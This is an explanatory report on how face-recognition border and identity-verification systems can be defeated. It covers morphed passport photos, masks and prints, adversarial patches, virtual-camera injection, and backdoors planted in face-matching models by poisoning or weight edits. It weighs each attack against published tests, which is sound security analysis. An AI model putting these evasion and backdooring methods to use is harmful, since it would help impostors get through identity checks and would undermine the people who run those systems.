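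Busch calls it a paradox that more accurate matchers are more vulnerable to morphs. Operators set the threshold using the scores of strangers, so that only one pair in 10,000 or one in a million passes by accident. A better network gives strangers lower scores, so the operator can lower the threshold and keep the same false match rate. The lower threshold is meant to let through old and badly lit photographs of the right person, but it also lets through morphs. In the earlier example, the traveller with an unrelated accomplice scored 0.57 and failed at a threshold of 0.60. He would pass if a better model allowed the operator to lower the threshold to 0.50. The false match rate would not show this change because it covers only accidental matches.

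Ngan suggested that the morphing problem might go away by itself if developers concentrated on telling twins apart. That is plausible for future products, since a matcher that could separate twins would have to rely on details so fine that one picture could hardly contain two people's versions of them.

Annalisa Franco, one of the three researchers who described the attack in 2014, gave the same workshop a more favourable account. Her early results indicate that matchers are getting better at resisting morphs, even as the morphs improve, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Her measure, morphing attack potential, counts how many matchers a morph fools and on how many live pictures of each contributor. In an example from Busch with four matchers and five live pictures, 85% of morphs fool at least one matcher at least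 once, but only 28% fool all four every time. The second figure matters more to a traveller who doesn't know which matcher the airport has bought. The two accounts may differ because of the measures, the matchers or the morphs.

New kinds of morph keep appearing. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a new type against three commercial matchers. On one set of faces, 98.7% of the morphs fooled all three matchers, and on a second set, made up of computer-generated faces, 63.6% did. Each matcher's threshold allowed one false match in a thousand, far laxer than the one in a million at which NIST reports its best border results, so an operator who sets a stricter threshold should do somewhat better.

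### What people notice

Research suggests that an officer standing next to the gate may well miss a morph that the software accepts. David Robertson, who studies face perception at the University of Strathclyde, told the May 2026 workshop that untrained people accepted just over two thirds of morphs that blended the two faces equally as pictures of the fraudster. Explaining what morphs are improved this by "only 10 percent", Biometric Update reports. Whether that means ten percentage points or a tenth of the original rate, people who knew about morphs still accepted more than half of them. Other studies have found that professionals do no better than the public.

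Robertson explains that people are good at recognising faces they know, even across very different photographs, but bad at matching an unfamiliar face to a picture of it. Almost everyone therefore sees something odd in a morph of two celebrities, while a morph of two strangers just looks like another stranger. He would rely first on "super-recognisers", the few people who are naturally good at matching unfamiliar faces, instead of trying to train everybody else. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate has argued that staff will still need training however good the algorithms become. Both could be right, because someone has to decide what to do when a detector flags a photograph.

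### Detectors that see only the photograph

A morph detector is software that checks whether a photograph is a morph. Single-image detectors use only the suspect photograph. A passport office needs this kind when an application arrives by post or online, because it may have no trusted picture of the applicant for comparison.

These detectors search for traces of blending, such as a shadow around the iris, unnatural skin texture or the wrong mixture of fine and coarse detail. Some examine camera noise, since every camera leaves its own faint pattern of imperfections in its pictures. Busch told Science Norway that a morph contains a mixture of two such patterns. But each morphing method leaves different traces, and retouching can remove many of them.

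In NIST's first rounds of testing, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag one in a hundred genuine photographs (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*). One detector, from the University of Bologna, missed only 5% of the morphs in one set, but that set was made with the university's own methods. This exception shows that such a detector learns to recognise the work of a particular tool.

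The software has improved greatly since then, but the same weakness remains. Ngan and Grother wrote in 2025 that single-image detectors work on morphs from tools whose output was in their training data, but are often very inaccurate on unfamiliar types. Ngan repeated the point in May 2026, after NIST had added morphs from two newer generative methods to its tests. An intelligence service that wrote its own morphing software and kept it secret would have a good chance of evading such a detector.

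Academic results from 2026 show that morph detectors have improved but still make many errors. Studies usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs missed equals the share of honest photographs flagged. In *R-FLoRA*, Ramachandra (2026) tested a new single-image detector on two collections of faces that it had not seen in training. Its equal error rates were 7.1% and 15.3%, while those of nine rival detectors ranged from 13% to 57%. To catch 99% of the morphs, however, the new detector had to flag 18% of the honest photographs in one collection and 43% in the other. The test was also easier than a real attack, because the detector had already trained on the seven morphing methods used in the test.

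Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. One of the nine rivals, MADation, had an equal error rate of about 50% on Ramachandra's first collection. *Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) reports a rate of about 12% for two versions of MADation on morphs made from the same London collection of faces, but with different training data and a different mix of morphs. A passport office that had read only one of the two papers before buying the detector would badly misjudge its accuracy.

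Some passport offices still accept photographs on paper and scan them. To test how this affects morph detection, Paulo and colleagues printed and scanned 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs, then ran eight single-image detectors trained only on digital pictures. The detectors' average equal error rate rose from 11% to about 42%. Scan resolution hardly mattered, and a second scanner gave nearly the same result.

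| Single-image detector | Equal error rate, digital | After printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ (best of the eight) | 1.1% | 7–8% |
| Average of the eight | 11% | 42% |
| FD-MAD (worst after scanning) | 5.1% | 76–78% |

FD-MAD is an earlier design by the same three researchers and came second on the digital pictures. An equal error rate above 50% means it did worse than chance, because it tended to rate genuine photographs as more suspicious than morphs.

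The same morphs still fooled face matchers. Paulo and colleagues tested four academic face matchers at a threshold of one false match in a thousand. Depending on the matcher and the type of morph, between 71% and 99% of the digital morphs matched both contributors, as did between 81% and over 99% of the printed and scanned ones. A likely reason is that printing and scanning blur the fine traces that detectors rely on but preserve the overall structure of the face, which matchers use.

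The study used one printer, and earlier work suggests that detectors also trained on scanned pictures should do better. SelfMAD++ shows that the collapse is not inevitable. But an agency cannot assume that a detector that handles scanned photographs badly will flag too many rather than too few. In NIST's 2020 tests most detectors flagged nearly all scanned photographs, morphed or not, whereas FD-MAD let more morphs through.

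A test with 204 honest photographs is also too small to show how a detector would perform at a false detection rate (the share of honest photographs it wrongly flags) that a busy passport office could tolerate. NIST's current summary table reports the morph miss rate at a false detection rate of three in a thousand, which would be less than one of the 204 photographs. Tests of this size can still rank detectors.

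### Detectors that also see the traveller

Live-comparison detectors, which researchers call differential, compare the suspect photograph with a trusted picture of the person presenting it, such as one taken at an airport gate. Ngan and Grother report that these detectors' accuracy is more consistent across morphing methods, including methods that NIST has kept secret from developers. Most of the detectors are built on face recognition, so they rely more on whose face is in the photograph than on the traces of a particular tool.

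One way to do this is to subtract one embedding from the other and train a classifier to recognise differences typical of morphs. Another, demorphing, removes the live face from the passport photograph and reconstructs what remains. If the photograph is genuine, the result still shows the traveller, but if it is a morph, the result should resemble the accomplice, which would also give investigators a face to look for. NIST has recently begun testing demorphing as a separate task.

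Jin and colleagues propose blending the passport photograph with the live picture and measuring how much closer the blend is to the traveller than the original photograph was. In the idealised geometry above, the score for a morph of two strangers would rise from 0.71 to 0.92, while an honest photograph that already scores 0.90 would reach only 0.97. They report favourable results on some standard sets of morphs. But if embeddings followed the halfway rule exactly, the second score could be calculated from the first, and the extra step would add nothing. The method can help only if a matcher treats a blend of two pictures of one person differently from a blend of two people. Jin and colleagues argue that modern matchers do, because they are trained to ignore variation between pictures of the same person.

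This method works only if someone has a trusted picture for comparison. One is available at the border, but by then the passport has already been issued. If the applicant is renewing, the passport office may be able to compare the new photograph with older ones, provided those are genuine. It can also search the new photograph against its whole collection. Ngan says early results for renewals are promising, because a morph may return high scores for more than one person.

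### What a 72% detection rate means at an airport

Ngan told the May 2026 workshop that the best detectors were very close to being useful in operation. Her example was one of the leading live-comparison detectors, which catches roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one in a hundred honest travellers. In 2020, every live-comparison detector that NIST tested missed a very high share of morphs at that false-alarm rate.

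Suppose that 100,000 travellers pass through an airport and ten of them carry morphed passports. The detector catches about seven of the ten. It also flags about 1,000 honest people, so only about one alarm in 140 is genuine, which is the base-rate problem again. Officers who picked travellers at random would have to examine about 10,000 for each morph they found, so the detector still makes their search about 70 times more efficient.

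Whether that is good enough depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. If only one traveller in a million carries one, officers would work through some 14,000 false alarms for each morph caught. It also depends on how many officers are available. At CBP's new walk-through lanes, which handle up to 3,500 passengers a day, the detector would send about 35 honest passengers to an officer each day, on top of the 175 whom the matcher may fail to match. At three false alarms per thousand, it would send only about ten, but it would also catch fewer morphs.

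Ngan and Grother also describe shortening the queue by making the face matcher slightly less strict, so that the two systems together reject no more honest travellers than before. This lets more ordinary impostors through. An airport that did this would be accepting more of one kind of fraud to reduce another, without knowing how common either is.

For now, Ngan suggests running detectors "behind the scenes" and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This would delay nobody and would produce the first real evidence of how many morphs are in circulation, but the investigation would come too late to stop a smuggler's client who is already in Canada. An intelligence officer has more to lose from a late discovery, because the border system may by then hold his live photograph, and his service would have to assume that the name, the passport and the accomplice were compromised.

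## Can a traveller or applicant deceive the camera?

A traveller can falsify the live picture rather than the photograph on file. In a presentation attack, he shows the camera something false, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a replayed video. He can also wear or carry an adversarial example, an object with a pattern designed to make the model err. To a person, it looks like just a sticker or an odd pair of glasses. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the software.

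Researchers have made all three work in tests. Whether any would help an intelligence officer depends on what result he needs from the software and on who is watching him try.

### Matching someone else, or failing to match yourself

Evasion, which means failing to match your own record, is usually easier than impersonation, which means matching one chosen person. With the invented threshold of 0.60 again, a man who scores 0.80 against an old photograph of himself has to lower his score by a little over 0.20 to evade a match, and a change to his embedding in almost any direction will lower it. To impersonate a stranger against whom he scores near 0, he has to raise his score by about 0.60. Only changes towards the stranger's embedding will help, and few changes are in that direction because an embedding has several hundred numbers.

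A missed match helps a traveller get past a watchlist camera, but at a passport check it alerts an officer. Hutson's *Is That Guacamole Actually My Mother?* describes a man from the Republic of Congo whom CBP caught with a fake French passport in 2018, two days after it began testing face matching at 14 airports. Hutson suggests that the man might have got through in "computer-confounding eyewear" or a specially designed baseball cap. But the software presumably exposed him because his face did not match the passport photo, so he needed to look like the man in the photo, and glasses that only hid his identity would not have helped.

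The officer who first visited as Martin Vogel and returns as Erik Lund has a harder task, because he must match Lund's photograph without matching Vogel's record. A disguise that prevents the match with Vogel will tend to prevent the match with Lund too. He could avoid this only by wearing the same disguise in his passport photograph and at every later crossing.

The simplest impersonation needs only the passport of someone who looks similar. DHS tested this in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a trial of commercial products that check people's identity over the internet. Impostors who were demographically similar to their targets raised the false match rate 11-fold on the median system, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, and only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate acceptable. Shufti, one of the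 better performers, says it made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. An impostor chosen for his resemblance to the passport holder should succeed more often than one who merely belongs to the same demographic group.

### Who is watching

At a staffed border lane, an officer can ask a traveller to take off his glasses or hat and can examine his skin up close. A printed patch on the forehead is much easier to notice than a morph. The traveller also gets only one attempt.

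Nobody inspects travellers closely at an unattended gate, but the operator still owns the camera, controls the lighting and can post staff within sight. A printed photo held up to the lens would be conspicuous there, but a good mask or patterned glasses might not be.

Evasion is best suited to street cameras, because nobody asks passers-by to face the lens and a missed match leaves an operator nothing to investigate. Poor angles and uneven light also help the evader, as they did in the kiosk pictures. But a street camera takes many pictures of each person, and the evader has to avoid a match in all of them.

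A remote enrolment service accepts applications from a phone it does not control, in a room it cannot monitor. It receives only what the phone sends, so an applicant can rehearse in private, hold anything in front of the camera or bypass the camera altogether.

### Masks, prints and screens

Software that looks for presentation attacks is often sold as "liveness detection". Passive products analyse an existing picture or video, while active ones ask the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Passive detection also matters at borders, because in some countries the equipment at the control point has no detection hardware and relies on a remote server to analyse the image.

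Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. They used about 20,000 images of nine kinds of attack and about 21,000 genuine images, mostly stills. They named only the kinds of attack that several developers could already detect, and kept the rest secret to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test. All 82 algorithms looked for impersonation, and 27 also looked for evasion.

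The table gives the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when set to wrongly flag one in a hundred honest pictures.

| Kind of attack | Missed when looking for impersonation | Missed when looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Print or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
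| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

No single product achieved all the results in either column, because a different algorithm often came first on each row. Ngan said that some developers' algorithms could catch two or three types of attack "but none caught them all", according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*. Adding the scores of four of the better algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation.

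The silicone result rests on 207 images, so the true miss rate could be about 1%. When pictures were zoomed in so that the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were out of view, every algorithm made more errors, and some made many more. The detectors had evidently learned, in part, to spot someone holding a picture.

In every row of the table, the software was worse at detecting evasion than impersonation, though the images were largely the same. This may be partly because fewer algorithms attempted the evasion task. It is still a concern for anyone guarding a watchlist, because evasion is also easier to attempt. Every attack in the test was publicly documented, so developers had a chance to prepare for it. They would not have that chance if an intelligence service used an unpublished kind of mask.

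DHS has run two trials. In the first, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, it tested six active and 15 passive systems using 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The simplest attacks used prints and pictures on screens, others used paper masks and video playback, and the most sophisticated needed specialised hardware and a significant investment, according to Facephi, a vendor that took part. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system let through 88% of the screen and printout attacks, while the median was 2%.

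Some of this security made it harder for honest users to pass. The median active system accepted them 85% of the time and the worst only 41%. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people. The median passive system accepted all honest users, though the worst accepted only 62%.

The successor trial, RIVR, assessed six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting honest users, but only one, from Paravision, met the minimum for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Paravision's system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users. Of the six active systems, three met the minimum for stopping attacks and two met the minimum for accepting honest users.

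A miss rate of 1.7% is less reassuring if an applicant can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, someone allowed ten attempts would have about a 16% chance of getting through. Attempts with the same mask are not independent, because a mask that fails once will probably fail again, and one that works may keep working for everyone who has a copy.

Poor conditions make the trade-off worse. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on honest people only, using pictures of 634 volunteers taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of honest users, and the researchers passed a system if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. Seven passed in office light with a member of staff guiding the volunteer. Four passed when an app took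 the picture automatically, and only one passed in dim light. The worst-affected system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of the volunteers who used an iPhone in dim light.

Howard and colleagues point out that nearly everyone who uses such a service is honest, so its owner comes under pressure to loosen the settings until the complaints stop. The looser settings also apply in good light, where stricter ones would have caught more attacks. Operators of airport gates face the same pressure. Where fraud is rare and delays cause serious problems, NIST recommends measuring detectors at a fixed low rate of false alarms, giving electronic gates as an example.

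### Patterns that confuse the model

In 2016, researchers printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. They could calculate the pattern because they had the network itself (white-box access). Someone attacking a border matcher would normally have to design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that the real one made the same mistake. The practical importance of these attacks depends largely on whether errors carry over between models in this way, which is called transfer.

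McAfee's exercise with the hypothetical no-fly passenger, described in *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020), did not settle the question. The team used an image-translation network to turn a picture of the passenger into a passport-style picture of his accomplice. The result is close to a morph, and it deceives the system through the photograph on file rather than anything worn at the gate. Biometric Update noted that the scenario also assumed the government had a picture of the accomplice but none of the passenger, which would be strange for someone on a no-fly list. One of the researchers told IFSEC Insider that they would have loved to test a real-world system but had run only white-box tests and "grey-box" tests, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the system.

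Researchers have more recently tried to do without inside knowledge. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a printed forehead patch to evade recognition, using only the similarity scores returned by one research model, ArcFace. Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, a model not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

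The comparison tests suggest that this result reflects FaceNet's fragility rather than excellent transfer. When the researchers digitally covered foreheads with a piece of another person's photograph, FaceNet failed to match 68% of the faces in one collection. A plain grey rectangle caused it to fail on 16%. The figures for ArcFace were about 6% and 2%. Covering a forehead with almost anything evidently disrupts FaceNet, so its failures are weak evidence that the patch would transfer to a sturdier model. The patch's pattern clearly matters for ArcFace, the model on which the researchers designed it. They did not test any commercial product.

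The patch might also fail to hide someone from a street camera. A minute of video at 25 frames a second contains 1,500 frames, so a system that failed to recognise the wearer in 99% of them would still succeed in about 15. A system that searches only one frame per person would be much easier to evade.

Designing the patch took roughly 10,000 queries to ArcFace, each of which returned a score. Commercial face-matching services limit how fast customers can send queries, so such an attack would take minutes or hours, according to Kaznacheev and colleagues. A border gate is a far greater obstacle, because it only opens or stays shut, and each query requires a person to stand in front of it. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) also reports that its attack worked on models it had not targeted, but with digital images that nobody printed or wore.

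The claim that physical adversarial examples are mainly a laboratory threat therefore holds up well for staffed borders. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier studies gave the attacker more computing power or access than he would have in practice. It reports success rates of up to 100% for its own attack, tested on five commercial services and three devices. This is the best evidence that worn accessories can defeat products on sale, but an insider first had to enrol while wearing the accessory, so the attack is a backdoor as well as a trick at the camera.

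Deception is a greater concern where nobody is watching the camera. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) impersonated people by showing a camera printed photographs of them under altered lighting, without knowing the inner workings of the models they attacked. The prints fooled the liveness check more than 96% of the time and the whole chain of checks 88% of the time. Any officer would have noticed the prints, but many door-entry systems are unattended. Cao and colleagues also surveyed people in the industry, who rated crude, cheap and visible attacks like this one as more dangerous to commercial systems than subtle ones. Some said that similar attacks had already threatened their products.

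*Ghost Attack*, a paper from October 2026, makes a comparable claim about unattended kiosks and indoor security systems. It says that its attack, adapted from a nineteenth-century illusion, needs hardware that takes little skill to use. In the experiments, the camera photographed faces on a laptop screen instead of living people, and the paper's claim that living people would make no difference is untested. The check that the rephotographed faces still matched used a false match rate of 1% or 5%, at least 10,000 times laxer than NIST's one in a million.

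For an intelligence service, these experiments point towards doors, kiosks and phones rather than staffed borders.

### When the camera belongs to the applicant

Injection attacks suit remote enrolment because the applicant controls the phone or computer. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two forms, both using a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a physical camera. In one, the attacker sends a synthetic video prepared beforehand. In the other, a real camera films him while software replaces his face with the target's, so the false face moves when he does. The second form can undermine active checks, since he can turn his head on request. He needs pictures of the target and control of his own device, but he does not need to know how the matcher works internally if the false face is a good enough likeness.

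At an airport gate, the operator owns the camera and its cable, so injecting a video would require tampering with the equipment or breaking into the network. This is much harder than installing a program on one's own phone.

Successful injection at enrolment does not by itself get anyone across a border. An applicant who enrols with somebody else's face will fail to match it when he arrives. Injection helps only if the picture resembles him as well, as a morph does, or if the intelligence service wants only an approved application or an online account. An officer travelling under a false name with his own photograph has no reason to inject anything.

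An attacker may not need to beat the liveness check, because remote enrolment has other weak points. In RIVR's test of software that checks photographed identity documents, one of seven systems met the security target and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

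Defenders look for injection by checking where the video came from as well as what it shows. Their software searches the data stream and the device for signs of a virtual camera, an emulator (a program that imitates a phone) or an altered app, according to Biometric Update's *New spying threats force rethink of biometric identity checks*. *Virtual camera detection* reports that its method works well against video injected through virtual-camera software. That result does not establish that the method would also work against an attacker who alters the app instead.

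Independent testing of defences against injected video lags behind. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards, the international rules for testing presentation attack detection, define a presentation attack as something presented to the equipment that captures the face, and injected video bypasses that equipment. NIST excluded injection from its evaluation for this reason, but acknowledged that software on a personal device cannot readily tell a virtual camera from a real one. The published results of the DHS liveness trials also concern presentation attacks. No public comparison of injection detectors appears to come close to the scale of these tests.

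Most figures on how common injection attacks are come from companies that sell protection against them. A vendor can count the attacks its product blocked but not those it missed, and a rising count may reflect more attacks, more customers or a more sensitive detector. Even accurate claims need context. Identy.io announced in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) that it was the only one of 18 vendors in RIVR to let no attack through. This fits the anonymised results, in which one active system stopped every attack. But that system also rejected about 6% of honest users, just over the trial's 5% limit.

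There is even less evidence about states. No public case appears to show an intelligence service injecting video into a visa or border enrolment system. Biometric Update links injection attacks to a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The warning describes Chinese intelligence officers posing as recruiters to win over people with access to secrets, and the connection to synthetic video is the outlet's own argument.

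## Can the face matching model be tampered with before it is installed?

Masks, patches and injected video have to work during the check, often while somebody is watching. An intelligence service that could alter the face matching model before it was installed would avoid that risk. Its officer would arrive undisguised, with an unaltered passport photograph, and the software would make the mistake the service had planned.

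There are two main ways to tamper with a face matching model before it is installed. One is data poisoning, which means corrupting the data developers use to train or update the model. The other is editing the finished model's weights, the millions of numbers set during training. Either method can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only for inputs the attacker has chosen. Researchers have planted backdoors in many face matching models, but only in models they were free to change.

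### Who handles a model on its way to the gate

Developers often download their training photographs from the internet, and many build on a model that somebody else has already trained. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) point out in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that developers have a strong incentive to use public models, which are free and have excellent test scores, and that they often retrain only the last part on their own examples. An attacker could download a popular model, alter it and publish it as an improved version. It is unclear whether any vendor of face matching systems for borders starts from a public model.

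In a thesis on backdoors in face recognition, Unnervik (2024) argues that as training demands more computing power and expertise, third parties come to provide deep learning as a service, and their customers give up control and oversight of it. DHS is in this position, since it develops little of its AI entirely in-house.

The table shows the stages a face matching model goes through before it is installed at the gate. It is inferred from how companies usually build and deliver such software, and is not a record of known attacks.

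| Stage | Who could alter the model | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | A data supplier or labeller, or someone who posts pictures online | A way to get enough chosen pictures into the collection |
| Public weights | Anyone who publishes an altered copy | A developer who downloads that copy |
| Vendor | An employee, or an intruder in the vendor's network | Control of the training, or permission to change the weights |
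| Integrator, which joins the matcher to cameras and databases | Its engineers | Access to the model file, which the vendor may have encrypted |
| Updates | Whoever builds or delivers a new version | A way to pass off the altered file as genuine |
| Operator | A system administrator | Access to the server that runs the matcher |

An attacker who tampers with the model early may reach many customers but cannot choose which ones. Tampering shortly before installation lets him target a particular border, but the next update may replace the altered model. An employee of the vendor is best placed, because he can alter one customer's copy and do so again with each new version.

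Chen and colleagues call backdoors that require changes to the training data "far from feasible", since attackers often do not know which system they face. That is a good objection when the attacker is a criminal with few resources, but an intelligence service can find out who won a government contract and try to recruit someone who works there.

### Backdoors that respond to a trigger

Most published backdoors respond to a trigger, such as a patch or a patterned pair of glasses. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training photographs, across many different faces, and labels them all as the same person. Training pushes pictures with the same label close together, so the network learns to give the trigger more weight than the face. The other training pictures are normal, so the network still compares faces without the trigger as an untampered one would.

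Border matchers are harder to poison than systems that sort faces into a fixed list of known people, because they compare people who were not in the training data. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth et al. (2025) found that older attacks worked on fixed-list systems but performed poorly on matchers of this kind. Their own method succeeded, but it required control of the training process as well as the data.

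*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. The study, by researchers at the French company Thales and French research institutes, is the most complete test so far because it covers the whole chain of software instead of the matcher alone. In this chain, one model finds the face in the picture and marks its eyes, nose and mouth, a second checks for presentation attacks, and a third produces the embedding. The researchers tried 20 combinations of models and 15 attack scenarios, with a backdoor in only one model at a time.

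The attack needs two people. An insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears the same trigger can match the insider's record. In one of the 20 combinations, with the backdoor in the model that finds the face, up to 93% of pairs of different people wearing the trigger passed every stage and matched. The highest rates were 83% with the backdoor in the presentation attack detector and 71% with it in the embedding model.

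The backdoor worked best in the model that finds the face, even though that model does not compare faces. It makes the model misplace the eyes and mouth, so the software rotates and crops the picture wrongly. The later models were not trained on faces distorted this way, so they tend to classify them as live and give them similar embeddings. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) examines the face-finding model separately.

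All three of these figures come from a digital wave pattern laid over the whole face, which nobody could easily wear. With a small patch and a backdoor in the embedding model, only about 20% of pairs got through, mainly because the presentation attack detector rejected most of the pictures. In a test of a real object, a beige sticky note, on ten people over two days, about 70% of pairs matched when both pictures came from the same day, but only about 20% when they came from different days. The different-day figure is the relevant one for a border, because travellers enrol long before they arrive. In another test, two people who each showed the camera the same printed pattern matched more than 95% of the time, but an officer would almost certainly notice the sheet of paper.

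The insider's enrolment is a further obstacle. Software that checks photograph quality accepted 70% to 90% of the pictures with triggers, but a passport clerk would reject a picture of someone with a sticky note on his face. Make-up would be a better trigger. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a backdoor that responds to subtle make-up and says that attackers now use hats, glasses and other natural accessories as triggers.

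A backdoor that let one person match anybody would remove the need for an insider. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) proposed one. When Le Roux and colleagues tried this kind of attack on embedding models trained by current methods, it succeeded in at most about 15% of comparisons.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a small share of the training photographs. In one model, the backdoor worked when one photograph in 2,000 carried the trigger, or 500 in a collection of a million, and failed at one in 10,000. The researchers think that at lower rates the network trains on altered photographs so rarely that what it learns from one is lost before the next.

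They also found a defence. Networks tend to learn the poisoned identity faster than real ones, because a patch is simpler than a face. Removing the ten identities that the network learned fastest eliminated the backdoor in all five models they tested, without making them less accurate. But only the company that trains the model can do this, and a border agency that buys the finished product would have to trust that the company had done it.

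Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, agreed with sceptics that training data and models are hard to reach, so they poisoned the enrolment photograph instead. They lit the room with flickering lamps that looked normal to people but left coloured stripes in the camera's picture. An attacker under similar light could then pass as the person who had enrolled. This worked in up to 88% of cases in simulation and up to 40% in physical tests with three attempts allowed. The attacker must control the lighting at both enrolment and entry, which an insider might be able to do in an office building but a traveller could not do at an airport.

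### Poisoning the check for masks and screens

An attacker could also poison the software that detects presentation attacks, instead of the matcher, so that it accepts one particular fake. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) demonstrates this by hiding features of a chosen fake picture in photographs of live people. The altered photographs look almost the same as the originals to a person, but a detector trained on them learns to treat those features as signs of a live face.

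On one of two public collections of videos, two detectors accepted the chosen fake every time, but the researchers had replaced 50% of the live training images for one detector and 60% for the other. On the second collection, the highest acceptance rates they report were 40%, with 60% of the live images replaced, and 43%, with 80% replaced. An attacker would probably have to be the company that supplies the training images to replace half of the live ones.

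Iwamatsu and colleagues call the attack a realistic threat that is hard to detect, because the detector's overall accuracy barely changes. Their results support this for only one of the two detectors that accepted the fake every time. That detector's average error rate fell slightly, from 2.6% to 2.0%. The other's rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a buyer should notice in a routine test.

### Hiding one person, or merging two

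An intelligence officer would rather not carry a trigger. Zehavi and colleagues, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, built backdoors that respond to a particular person's unaltered photographs. Of all the published attacks on face matching, these are the closest to what an intelligence service would want. One kind hides a person by stopping the model from matching two photographs of him. The other merges two people, so that the model treats them as one.

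The backdoor works because the embeddings of one person's photographs all point in roughly the same direction. Each embedding can be thought of as the sum of a part common to all of that person's photographs and a part specific to the individual picture, with its own light, expression and head angle. The backdoor makes the model ignore the direction of the common part. The remaining parts point in all directions, so the embeddings of two photographs of the hidden man are no more alike than those of two strangers.

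Suppose, again with invented scores, that two photographs of him used to score 0.80 and that nearly all of that came from the common part. Without the common part, they score close to 0, far below the threshold of 0.60.

The change hardly affects anyone else. An embedding in the model they used has 512 numbers, and different people's embeddings are spread over all of these dimensions, so on average only 1/512 of the squared length of another person's embedding lies along the direction that the model now ignores. If two photographs of another traveller used to score 0.80, they now score about 0.7996.

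To merge two people, an attacker makes the model ignore the direction in which their embeddings differ, leaving only what the embeddings have in common. The score between photographs of two unrelated people then rises from about 0 to about 0.67, and the gate opens. But the change also removes part of what identified each person, so the score between two photographs of the same man falls from 0.80 to 0.67. At a threshold of 0.70, neither comparison would succeed. Zehavi and colleagues used a further adjustment to raise these scores, at the risk of more errors on other people.

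The attacker needs the model's weights and some photographs of the chosen people. He doesn't need the training data, and he doesn't have to retrain the model or know the threshold or whose faces the border agency has on file. An intelligence service can photograph its own officers, so it lacks only access to the weights.

The researchers tested the method on an open-source version of FaceNet, a research model from 2015, and repeated each attack 100 times. The unmodified model correctly classified 99.35% of pairs of face photos in a standard test.

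| What the backdoor did | Comparisons in which it worked | Accuracy on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Hid one of ten celebrities | 97.0–98.3% | 99.25–99.38% |
| Hid all ten in the same model | 96.4–97.8% | 98.87% |
| Merged one of four very dissimilar pairs | 98.1–98.5% | 99.23–99.33% |
| Merged all four pairs in the same model | 97.9–99.1% | 98.98% |

One of the four pairs was the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, and the altered model matched them as the same person in 98.47% of comparisons. Accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points in most of the experiments and rose slightly in a few. Several backdoors in one model barely interfered with each other, even though the researchers installed each without allowing for the others. Two rival services could therefore alter the same public model without either knowing about the other's change.

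Merging was less reliable for people chosen at random. It worked in 95% of comparisons on the standard test and 77% on a harder one, in which the pairs of different people look alike. The harder test needs a stricter threshold for declaring a match, which makes merging harder and hiding easier. Hiding a random person worked in 97% of comparisons on the standard test and over 99% on the harder one. A border matcher set to allow one false match in a million would use a stricter threshold than either test, so hiding should remain effective at borders more often than merging.

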